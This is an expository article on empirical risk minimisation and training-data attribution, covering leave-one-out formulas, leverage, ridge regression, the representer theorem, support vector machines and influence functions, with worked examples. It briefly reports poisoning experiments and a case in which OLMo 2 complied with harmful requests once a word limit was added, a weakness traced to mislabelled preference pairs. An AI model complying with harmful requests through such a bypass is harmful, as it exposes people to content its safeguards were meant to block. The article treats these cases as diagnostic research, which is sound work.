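# Empirical risk minimisation and how each training example shapes the final predictor

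## Learning as minimising average loss over a dataset

Empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to fit a machine-learning model, means choosing the parameters that give the smallest average error over a set of known examples. Linear regression works this way, and the training of a large language model roughly does too. The resulting parameters depend on all the examples together. Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a single prediction of the trained model back to the examples that contributed to it.

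### Loss, risk and the sample average

A training set consists of $n$ examples, $z_1,\dots,z_n$. In the most common case, each example is a pair $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ of an input and its corresponding output, such as a photograph and the word "cat", or the floor area of a flat and its price. The model is a function that turns inputs into predictions. Its parameters are the $p$ numbers in that function that training can change, written together as a vector $\theta$. The value of $p$ ranges from two for a straight line to billions for a large language model.

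The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example $z$. When the model predicts a price, the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted and true prices. When it predicts a label, the loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. This loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

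Low loss on the training set is not the real aim, since the answers there are already known. Suppose that all examples, including future ones, come independently from one fixed probability distribution $P$. Then the quantity of interest is the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute $R$. Anyone who holds the data can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training set, and look for the parameters that minimise it:

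$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta).$$

For any single $\theta$ fixed in advance, $L$ is a fair stand-in for $R$ because, by the law of large numbers, the average over $n$ independent draws converges to the expectation as $n$ grows. This argument does not cover $\hat\theta$, which the fitting procedure picks because its average on this particular sample is low. For example, a model that stores every training pair in a table and guesses at random on any other input has zero empirical risk however large $n$ is, but it is useless on new inputs.

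The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treats the step from $R$ to $L$ as an induction principle, an assumption that needs its own justification. The assumption is that the minimiser of $L$ has a population risk close to the lowest that the model class allows. For this to hold in the limit, he reports, it is necessary and sufficient that the two risks converge uniformly, over all parameter settings together:

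$$\Pr\Big\{\sup_\theta |R(\theta)-L(\theta)|>\varepsilon\Big\}\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

The lookup table fails this test because, for every $n$, some table has a large gap. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) dates the theory behind the condition to the late 1960s. It also gives a slightly weaker form, in which only gaps in the harmful direction, with population risk above empirical risk, have to vanish. Much older methods are instances of empirical risk minimisation. Squared loss gives least squares, and the negative logarithm of a probability density gives maximum likelihood.

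How many examples are enough depends on how flexible the model is. Vapnik measures flexibility by the VC-dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the model class can split into two groups in every possible way. For yes-or-no classification, with probability $1-\eta$, the population error exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h)+1)-\ln\eta}{n}}.$$

A linear rule on ten inputs has $h=11$. At 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of about 10 percentage points with 10,000 examples and about 68 points with 100, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and real gaps are often far smaller. But the trend is correct, and when $n/h$ is small, even zero training error does little to guarantee low error on new examples.

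### Regularisation

The usual remedy is to charge the model for complexity. In the commonest version, weight decay, training minimises

$$L(\theta)+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma>0$ sets how strongly the second term holds the parameters near zero. Fitting an odd example exactly often takes large parameters, and the penalty makes that expensive. The empirical risk at the new minimum is a little higher than before, in the hope of a lower population risk.

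Vapnik illustrates the gain with handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal database, 9,709 for training and 2,007 for testing. A five-layer neural network that minimised the plain empirical risk got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. The same architecture, trained with a method that includes a special form of weight decay, got 4.1% wrong. (Humans get about 2.5% wrong.)

The penalty contains no data, so it can't be attributed to any training example, but it shifts the minimum and changes the effect each example has on the predictor.

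### Next-token prediction has the same form

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts $\theta$ to make the average of $-\log p_\theta(\text{next token}\mid\text{preceding tokens})$ over the corpus small, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out. For a corpus of $D$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_D$ the objective is

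$$L(\theta)=\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}-\log p_\theta(x_k\mid x_{<k}),$$

an empirical risk like any other. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) puts typical values at around 2 nats per token (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give), against about 11 for random guessing. In probabilities, that is the difference between roughly 13% on the correct token, as a geometric mean, and one in 60,000.

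If the model could represent any set of conditional probabilities, the loss would be lowest when the probability of each token after a given string equalled the frequency with which that token follows the string in the corpus. Most long strings occur only once, so this minimiser would again be a lookup table, repeating the one continuation found in the corpus. A real language model has to use the same $\theta$ for strings of every length and content. This sharing lets text from one document affect predictions about another, but it also makes the effect hard to trace.

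Unlike examples in the textbook setting, neighbouring tokens are not independent draws. *Compute-Optimal LLMs* handles this by taking the expected loss of each token given the tokens before it, while *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) works with whole sequences from a process with limited memory. What counts as one example is also a matter of choice. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) list work that attributes behaviour to single tokens, individual samples (the usual unit), groups of samples and entire domains of text.

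### The trained model as a function of its data

So far we have varied $\theta$ while keeping the data fixed, but attribution requires varying the data while keeping the training recipe fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives a compact notation for this, which builds on earlier work by Ilyas and others.

We can give each example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, so that the objective becomes $\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting $w_i=0$ removes example $i$, and setting $w_i=2$ has the same effect on the objective as adding a second copy. The vector $w=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ therefore describes a dataset. The divisor stays at $n$ when an example is removed. This does not change where a plain average has its minimum, but it shifts the minimum slightly if the objective includes a penalty term, because the penalty then has slightly more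 weight relative to the remaining data.

The training map $A$ takes a weight vector to the trained parameters, $\theta=A(w)$. It includes everything about training other than the weights, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate and the penalty. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that each $w$ gives exactly one model.

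Then choose a query, the input or output to be explained, and a measurement $\phi(\theta)$, a single number recorded on it. Often this is the trained model's loss on one test example. Composing the two maps gives

$$f(w)=\phi(A(w)),$$

which takes a dataset straight to a measurement. In the example that Ilyas and Engstrom use, linear regression, the pieces are

$$A(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \phi(\theta)=(\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}-y_{\text{test}})^2,$$

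and $f(w)$ is the squared error at the test point after a fit with weights $w$.

With these weights, we can make many loose questions about data exact. We can measure what example $i$ did for a prediction by its leave-one-out effect, which is $f$ with $w_i=0$ minus $f$ with all weights at 1. If $\phi$ is a loss and the difference is positive, including the example lowered the loss. For a batch of documents, we set all their weights to zero together. Since weights can take any real value, we can also take the derivative of $f$ with respect to a single $w_i$ at $w_i=1$.

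Linear regression has a formula for $f$, but for most models the only way to evaluate $f$ at a new $w$ is to retrain from scratch. Computing the leave-one-out effects of all $n$ examples therefore takes $n$ further training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom define a predictive data attribution as an explicit function $\hat f$ that is quick to compute and approximates $f$. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same set-up for many queries at once, with a separate $f_q$ for each query $q$.

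### Gradient and Hessian

Two objects from calculus describe how a minimum responds when the weights change.

The gradient of the loss on one example, $\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta)$, is a list of $p$ numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss on $z_i$ rises as that parameter increases. Moving $\theta$ a short way against the gradient lowers the loss on $z_i$, and most training consists of many such small steps, each on an average over a batch of examples. At a minimum of the empirical risk no small step helps any further, so the average gradient is zero:

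$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)=0.$$

This does not make the individual gradients zero. An example that the model fits badly can have a large one, which the gradients of other examples cancel. The trained parameters are the point of balance, and changing a weight upsets it. (With weight decay, the gradient of the penalty joins the sum. Neural networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so for them the balance is only approximate.)

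How far the balance point then moves depends on the curvature of the empirical risk. The Hessian holds this information. It is the $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives,

$$H=\nabla^2_\theta L(\hat\theta),\qquad H_{jk}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}.$$

The gradient of the empirical risk is zero at the minimum $\hat\theta$, so a small displacement $\delta$ raises the risk by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian at $\hat\theta$. Changing a training example's weight barely shifts the minimum along directions where the risk rises steeply, but can shift it far along directions where the risk is nearly flat. The influence function estimates this shift from the example's gradient and the inverse of $H$, without retraining.

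$H$ is difficult to work with because it is so large. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) used ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its full Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries, and they computed only the part for the network's last layer.

### Why the link needs recovering

The trained parameters do not directly record each example's contribution. Every update adds a combination of many gradients to $\theta$, and the sum does not determine the individual gradients. The training software computes a gradient for each example and then discards it, as *Traceprop* (2026) points out in proposing to log compressed versions during the run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the effect of a single example as spread thinly over a vast number of parameters, with a low signal-to-noise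 ratio, so it would be hard to see even if one could isolate it.

Even a complete log of the updates would not by itself show how each example shaped the final predictor, because an early update changes the gradients of all later ones. The counterfactual effect on $f$ of changing $w$ is still well defined.

### What people want attribution for

Finding bad data is the most straightforward use. Jørgensen and colleagues took the fours and nines from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and relabelled 20% of the nines, nearly 1,200 images, as fours. They trained a small network on these images and estimated how much giving each one extra weight would raise the loss on the test images that the network got wrong. A simple cut-off on this score flagged almost 90% of the mislabelled images and only 0.4% of the correctly labelled ones. The separation was much weaker on chest X-rays. For one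 misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had false labels, but chance alone would give one or two, so that case is little evidence. Attackers may also plant bad data deliberately. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, poisoned training sets in controlled attacks, and their method retrieved the poisoned examples.

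A second reason is to explain behaviour that nobody intended. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that OLMo 2, an open language model, sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The model had almost always refused the same requests before the stage of its training that used 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Leave-one-out retraining would have required 378,341 runs. Xiao and Aranguri instead ranked the pairs by how closely the internal activity that each one encouraged resembled the unwanted change. Some pairs near the top had the harmful answer marked as "preferred". Removing 30,000 high-ranking pairs and retraining reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%. The ranking uses no derivative of $f$, but the explanation is convincing because of the retraining, which evaluates $f$ at a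 new $w$.

Some causes lie outside $w$, though. OpenAI traced its models' excessive mentions of goblins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many examples in later fine-tuning data also contained the word. Those examples belong to $w$, while the reward signal is part of the recipe $A$, so an attribution over training examples could have found the examples and missed the reward signal.

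In July 2026, SOCAN, the Canadian society that collects licence fees for songwriters and composers, announced that it would work with the company Musical AI on paying creators whose music influences AI-generated tracks (SOCAN, 2026). The company's technology estimates what proportion of a generated track can be attributed to particular recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*. SOCAN's announcement gives no error rate for these estimates. Splitting royalties also requires more than the other uses do. A rough ranking is enough to find a bad label, but royalty shares must add up to a whole, and nothing in the definition of $f$ guarantees that the effects of single songs do.

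## How each example enters the fitted predictor: cases with exact answers

For a few kinds of model, a formula gives the fitted parameters in terms of the example weights, so we can calculate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Even when such a model has only one parameter, an example's share in a prediction differs from the effect of removing it.

### Pulls that balance

We can think of the negative gradient of an example's loss as that example's pull on the parameters. At a smooth minimum of the empirical risk, these pulls sum to zero.

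Take the simplest model, a single number $\theta$ that serves as the prediction for everything, and fit it with squared loss to the labels 1, 2 and 6. The pull of label $y_i$ is $y_i-\theta$, leaving out a factor of 2 that all the pulls share. The pulls sum to zero when $\theta$ is the mean, which is 3, and there they are $-2$, $-1$ and $3$. Without the 6, the other two labels pull the estimate down to 1.5. In general, writing $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the fit without example $i$,

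$$\hat\theta_{-i}=\hat\theta-\frac{y_i-\hat\theta}{n-1}.$$

The shift is proportional to the pull, and the factor $1/(n-1)$ is the same for every example.

That last part does not hold in linear regression. The prediction is $\theta^\top x$, and the residual $e_i=y_i-\hat\theta^\top x_i$ is the amount by which the fit misses label $i$. The pull is $x_ie_i$, again omitting the factor of 2, so at a minimum $\sum_i x_ie_i=0$. A miss of a given size pulls harder when the input is large, because a small change in the slope then changes the prediction a lot. How far the fit moves when that pull is removed also depends on the input.

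### Three points and one slope

Fit the line $y=\theta x$ to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The balance condition is

$$1(1-\theta)+2(2-2\theta)+3(6-3\theta)=23-14\theta=0,$$

so $\hat\theta=23/14\approx1.643$. The 14 is the sum of the squared inputs. The first two points lie on a line of slope 1 and the third on a line of slope 2, and the fit is a compromise between them.

| Point | Residual | Pull | Slope without the point |
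|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.643 | −0.643 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | −1.286 | −2.571 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 1.071 | 3.214 | 1.000 |

The point (2, 2) has the largest residual, but removing (3, 6) moves the slope two and a half times as far as removing (2, 2) does. The pulls rank the points correctly here but understate the gap, since the pull of (3, 6) is only a quarter larger than that of (2, 2).

Now use the line to predict at $x=4$. The prediction is a weighted sum of the three training labels:

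$$4\hat\theta=\tfrac{4}{14}\,y_1+\tfrac{8}{14}\,y_2+\tfrac{12}{14}\,y_3=0.286+1.143+5.143=6.571.$$

Removing (2, 2) raises the prediction from 6.571 to 7.600, even though the point's term in the sum is positive, at 1.143. The term therefore can't be read as the amount the point supplied to the prediction. Removal deletes the middle term and also reduces the divisor from 14 to 10, which enlarges the other two weights. Setting the label to zero while keeping the input deletes only the term, and gives 5.429. This is a different counterfactual from removal, because a point at (2, 0) is still evidence, and it favours a flatter line.

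### Leverage and the exact leave-one-out formula

The slopes in the last column of the table don't require three new fits. Write $S=\sum_jx_j^2$, so that $\sum_jx_jy_j=S\hat\theta$. Without example $i$ the slope is

$$\hat\theta_{-i}=\frac{S\hat\theta-x_iy_i}{S-x_i^2}.$$

Substituting $y_i=\hat\theta x_i+e_i$ turns the numerator into $(S-x_i^2)\hat\theta-x_ie_i$, and therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-i}=\hat\theta-\frac{x_ie_i}{S-x_i^2}=\hat\theta-\frac{x_ie_i}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=\frac{x_i^2}{S}.$$

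For (3, 6) the pull of 3.214 divided by $14-9=5$ is 0.643, and the slope falls to exactly 1.

The quantity $h_i$ is the leverage of example $i$ (it has nothing to do with the VC-dimension, which also goes by $h$). The three points have leverages of 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. With more parameters, let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The formula keeps its shape:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}=\hat\theta-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

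Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, proves the formula with the Sherman–Morrison identity, which updates the inverse of a matrix when a single product $x_ix_i^\top$ is subtracted from the matrix. Up to a constant, $X^\top X$ is the Hessian of the empirical risk, so the numerator is proportional to the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the example's loss. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ accounts for the curvature lost when the example is removed. The influence function, a linear estimate of the same shift, omits this factor, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that the estimate is comparatively inaccurate for models with many parameters.

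A second derivation, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, takes from Golub, Heath and Wahba, makes it easier to see what leverage means. Leave out example $i$, refit, and let $y_i^*$ be the new model's prediction at $x_i$. Now put the example back with $y_i^*$ as its label. It lies exactly on the fit, so nothing moves. The full fit and the left-out fit are therefore two fits to the same inputs that differ in one label. Fitted values in least squares are linear in the labels, and the coefficient of the fitted value $\hat y_i$ on its own label is $h_i$. So

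$$\hat y_i-y_i^*=h_i\,(y_i-y_i^*),\qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad y_i-y_i^*=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Leverage is thus the change in an example's prediction per unit change in its label. At (3, 6) it is 0.64. The full fit misses this label by 1.07, but a fit without the point misses it by 3, which raises the squared loss there from 1.15 to 9. A small training residual on a high-leverage example is therefore weak evidence that a model fitted to the other examples would predict it well.

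Ding lists several properties of leverage. It always lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the training set is $p/n$, so the average is necessarily high when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples. Leverage doesn't depend on the labels. In a regression with an intercept, it increases with the distance of $x_i$ from the centre of the inputs, measured relative to their spread. If $s$ examples share the same input, none of them can have leverage above $1/s$.

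In one of Ding's simulations, 100 inputs are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the labels follow a line of slope 3 plus noise, and one label is then raised by 8. If the bad label is at the last point, where the leverage is about 0.04, it raises the fitted slope by about 0.47. If it is at the fiftieth point, near the middle, the leverage is about 0.01 and the slope hardly changes, although the whole line moves up by about 0.08. A search for the largest residuals would flag the bad label in either position.

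Cook's distance, introduced in 1977, combines the two quantities into one score. It measures how far removing an example moves all the fitted values, relative to the noise level. For the three points it is 0.02, 0.58 and 3.6. Ding remarks that modern data analyses rarely include such checks and recommends them at least for a first look at the data.

### Ridge regression

Adding weight decay to least squares gives ridge regression, which minimises $\sum_i(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. This is the penalised objective from before multiplied by $n$, with $\lambda=n\gamma$. The pulls of the examples no longer cancel among themselves. They balance the penalty:

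$$\sum_i x_ie_i=\lambda\hat\theta.$$

The leave-one-out formula still holds with $X^\top X+\lambda I$ in place of $X^\top X$ in both the shift and the leverage, provided that $\lambda$ stays the same when the example is removed. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) includes a short proof and notes that the identity is exact for any set of inputs.

With $\lambda=6$, the slope for the three points drops from 1.643 to $23/20=1.15$, and the leverages fall to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. Removing (1, 1) now moves the slope by only 0.008 and removing (2, 2) by 0.038, both less than without the penalty. But removing (3, 6) moves it by 0.695, up slightly from 0.643. The penalty pulls the line away from that point, raising its residual from 1.07 to 2.55, and this increase outweighs the drop in leverage. Regularisation limits how strongly the fit responds to a label, but it can increase the effect of removing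 an example.

### The representer theorem

The ridge balance can also be read as a formula for the parameters. Dividing it by $\lambda$ gives

$$\hat\theta=\sum_i\alpha_ix_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e_i}{\lambda},$$

so the fitted parameter vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The same holds for a much larger family of models, known as kernel methods. These replace the input $x$ by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, which may be infinitely long, and predict with $f(x)=\langle\theta,\varphi(x)\rangle$. The kernel $K(x,x')=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle$ acts as a similarity score between two inputs, and often has a simple formula even when the feature list is infinite.

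The representer theorem, which goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba and which Schölkopf and colleagues later generalised, concerns any objective of the form

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big)+\Psi(\lVert\theta\rVert^2),$$

where $\Psi$ is strictly increasing. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it, the loss can be any function at all of the $n$ training predictions. Every minimiser then has the form

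$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_iK(x_i,x).$$

We can prove this by splitting $\theta$ into a combination of the training features $\varphi(x_1),\dots,\varphi(x_n)$ and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has zero inner product with every $\varphi(x_i)$, so it has no effect on the training predictions or the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, a nonzero remainder increases $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, and so the penalty. Dropping it lowers the objective, so a minimiser has no remainder. This last step requires $\Psi$ to be strictly increasing. *Kernel methods in machine learning* points out that if $\Psi$ is flat somewhere, some minimisers may lack this form.

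Gradient training that starts from $\theta=0$ gives the same result without a penalty, because every update is a combination of training features, so $\theta$ stays in their span. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) uses both this argument and the theorem in an attack that recovers training data from a model's outputs.

The theorem simplifies computation by reducing a search over possibly infinitely many parameters to a search over $n$ coefficients, one per example, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. It seems even more useful for attribution, because the prediction is already a sum with one term for each training example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, therefore treats each term as its example's individual contribution.

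The three points show how far to trust that reading. The ridge prediction at $x=4$ is 4.60, and here are three ways to divide it up.

| Point | Term in the sum over labels | Term in the representer sum | Change in prediction on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| (2, 2) | 0.80 | −0.40 | +0.15 |
| (3, 6) | 3.60 | 5.10 | −2.78 |
| Sum | 4.60 | 4.60 | −2.60 |

Both decompositions are exact and add up to the prediction, yet they disagree about the sign of the first two points. The representer terms have the better claim to describe influence, because they come from the pulls: (2, 2) holds the line down, and removing it lets the prediction rise. (With one parameter the signs always match in this way. With several they need not.)

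The representer terms still give the wrong size for the effect of removing an example. Deleting the term for (3, 6) and keeping the other coefficients fixed would give a prediction of −0.50, whereas refitting without (3, 6) gives 1.82, because the other coefficients change too. For example, the coefficient of (1, 1) goes from −0.025 to +0.091 because the refitted line passes below that point instead of above it.

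The theorem guarantees that suitable coefficients exist, but they are unique only if the training features are linearly independent. Three inputs on a single axis are not, so $\hat\theta=1.15$ can also be written as $1.15\times x_1$, with coefficients of zero for the other two points. That choice would attribute the whole prediction to (1, 1), the example whose removal matters least. Taking $\alpha_i$ from the balance of pulls is a sensible convention, but the theorem doesn't require it.

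Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, carried the idea over to neural networks by applying it to the last layer alone. That layer computes a linear function of the features $f_i$ which the earlier layers produce for input $x_i$. With weight decay of strength $\gamma$ on the last layer, zero gradient there means that its weights are $\sum_i\alpha_if_i^\top$, where

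$$\alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\gamma n}\,\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial s_i}$$

and $s_i$ is the vector of scores that the network gives to the classes for $x_i$. A training example with a positive coefficient for a class raises the score of that class on similar inputs, and one with a negative coefficient lowers it. In one case the network had labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that most strongly lowered the antelope score showed antelopes together with other animals, and the label named the other animal.

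They also corrupted 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs, then corrected labels in order of the size of $\alpha_i$. This recovered about as many of the false labels as ranking by influence functions did, and gave the best accuracy after retraining. On a larger pretrained image network, the decomposition took under a minute and reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. That match confirms the algebra but doesn't test how the outputs would change if an example were missing from the training set.

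The main limitation is that the sum treats the features $f_i$ as given, even though they were learned from all the training examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) raises this objection and adds that it is unclear how the method could explain a test loss rather than a score.

One way to avoid the problem of learned features is to keep the whole network close to a linear model. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, penalise the parameters' distance from a reference point and approximate the network around that point by a function linear in the parameters. The linearised model has one coefficient per training example and output, again proportional to the loss gradient. Removing examples sets their coefficients to zero and shifts the others by the change in their own gradients, just as for the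 three points. On handwritten threes and eights, a stronger penalty made the real network follow its linear approximation more closely but steadily lowered test accuracy, so the exact description is available mainly for networks that have learned less than they could.

### Examples whose removal changes nothing

Every training example has a term in the empirical risk and in that sense helps shape the predictor, but removing an example doesn't necessarily change where the minimum is.

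Support vector machines are the classic case. In the form that Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced, they separate two classes with a linear boundary in a high-dimensional feature space. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the predicted class, the training objective is a ridge penalty plus the hinge loss

$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_if(x_i)\big).$$

An example that lies on the correct side with a score beyond 1 has zero loss, and small changes to the parameters leave it at zero. Its pull is zero, and so is its coefficient in the representer sum. The examples with non-zero coefficients are the support vectors. They lie at the margin, where the score is exactly $\pm1$, or on the wrong side of it. (At the margin the loss has a kink and no single gradient. The balance there settles on some pull between zero and the full one.)

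Suppose a support vector machine must separate, without error, positive examples at 3, 5 and 9 on a line from negative examples at 1 and −2. The gap between the classes runs from 1 to 3, so the score is $f(x)=x-2$ and the boundary is at 2. Removing the examples at 5, 9 and −2, alone or together, doesn't change the score, because $f$ still satisfies the remaining conditions and no line with a smaller slope does. In least squares, the example at 9 would have had high leverage because it is far from the others.

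Removing the support vector at 3 moves the boundary to 3, halfway between 1 and 5. The example at 5, which had no effect while the example at 3 was present, becomes a support vector. If the training set had contained two copies of the example at 3, removing one would have changed nothing, even though at least one copy must have a positive coefficient. Removing an example with a zero coefficient therefore never changes the predictor, and removing one with a positive coefficient may not change it either.

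These facts also bound the errors that a support vector machine makes on left-out examples. Leaving out an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change the model, so if the full model classifies that example correctly, the model trained without it does too. The leave-one-out error is therefore at most the training error plus the fraction of support vectors, as *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification* notes. If 50 of 1,000 perfectly separated examples are support vectors, at most 5% of the examples can be misclassified when left out.

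Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, give a finer bound that holds when the data are separable and the boundary has no intercept term. The hinge loss on a left-out example is at most that example's coefficient in the full fit times the squared length of its feature vector. The resulting bound on the average loss, which they trace to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, needs no assumption about where the data came from.

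Least squares also has idle examples, although its loss has no flat region. In the exact formula, the shift is proportional to the residual, so removing a point on the fitted line does not change the line. Ding shows the same fact for data that arrive one at a time, where a new observation that the current fit predicts perfectly requires no adjustment.

Adding the point (14, 23) to the three earlier points leaves the slope at 23/14 ≈ 1.643, because the new point lies exactly on the fitted line. Its leverage is 0.93, so raising its label by 1 would raise the prediction at $x=14$ by 0.93. The new point also changes the effect of removing (3, 6), which now lowers the slope only to 1.627, where previously it fell to 1.000. An example with a leave-one-out effect of zero can therefore still determine how much the other examples matter.

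The zero-residual rule requires a leverage below 1, and this condition fails for models flexible enough to fit every label exactly. Such a model has zero residuals throughout and leverages of 1, and the leave-one-out formula becomes 0/0. Hastie resolves it by letting the ridge penalty shrink to zero, which selects the exact fit with the smallest $\lVert\theta\rVert$. (Gradient descent on squared loss from $\theta=0$ arrives at the same solution.) With $K$ now the matrix of inner products between training inputs, the error on a left-out example is

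$$y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i}=\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}},$$

which is generally not zero. For instance, take the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with labels 1 and 3. The smallest exact fit is $\hat\theta=(1,2)$. Without the second example it is $(1,0)$, which predicts 1 where the label was 3.

Raginsky and Recht express the square of this error as the squared distance of the example's features from the span of the others, multiplied by the increase in $\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$ from fitting the example. Here the two factors are 1 and $5-1=4$, so the squared error is 4. A model that fits every example has zero residuals, so a training loss near zero doesn't show whether the model would have predicted an example's label without training on it.

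## The influence function: how the minimum moves when one example's weight changes

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels, has no exact leave-one-out formula like the one for least squares. For this or any other model with a smooth loss, the influence function estimates the effect of leaving an example out by differentiating the fitted parameters with respect to that example's weight.

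### Differentiating the balance of gradients

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of one example's loss to the empirical risk:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\big\{L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\}.$$

In terms of example weights, this sets $w_i=1+n\varepsilon$ and leaves all the others at 1. Ordinary training is $\varepsilon=0$, and $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes the example.

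The minimum moves as $\varepsilon$ changes, but wherever it is, the gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

The left side equals zero for every $\varepsilon$ near zero, so its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. Here $\varepsilon$ appears both as the multiplier and inside the moving minimum, and the product and chain rules give

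$$\big[\nabla^2L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\varepsilon))\big]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket drops out and the first is the Hessian $H$. Solving for the derivative gives the influence function for the parameters:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

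For a measurement $\phi$ on a query, the chain rule multiplies this by the gradient of $\phi$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

To estimate the effect of removal, follow the tangent line from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The two minus signs cancel:

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta),\qquad \phi(\hat\theta_{-i})-\phi(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

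This formula uses the same sign convention as the leave-one-out effect, the value after removal minus the value before. If $\phi$ is a loss, a positive number means the example helped. Other works report the derivative itself, or the value before removal minus the value after, so their scores have the opposite sign. With weight decay, $H$ is the Hessian of the penalised objective and the rest of the formula stays the same.

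### What each factor does

The example pulls the parameters in the direction $-\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$, and removing the example removes that pull. The inverse Hessian converts this change into a movement of the parameters, which is largest in directions where the objective is nearly flat. The inner product with $\nabla\phi$ keeps only the part of the movement that affects the query, so removing an example can shift the parameters a long way without changing a particular prediction.

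Logistic regression shows all this in one line. With labels $y=\pm1$, write $\bar\pi$ for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The estimated effect of removing $(x,y)$ on the loss at a test point is

$$\frac1n\;y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\bar\pi_{\text{test}}\,\bar\pi\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x.$$

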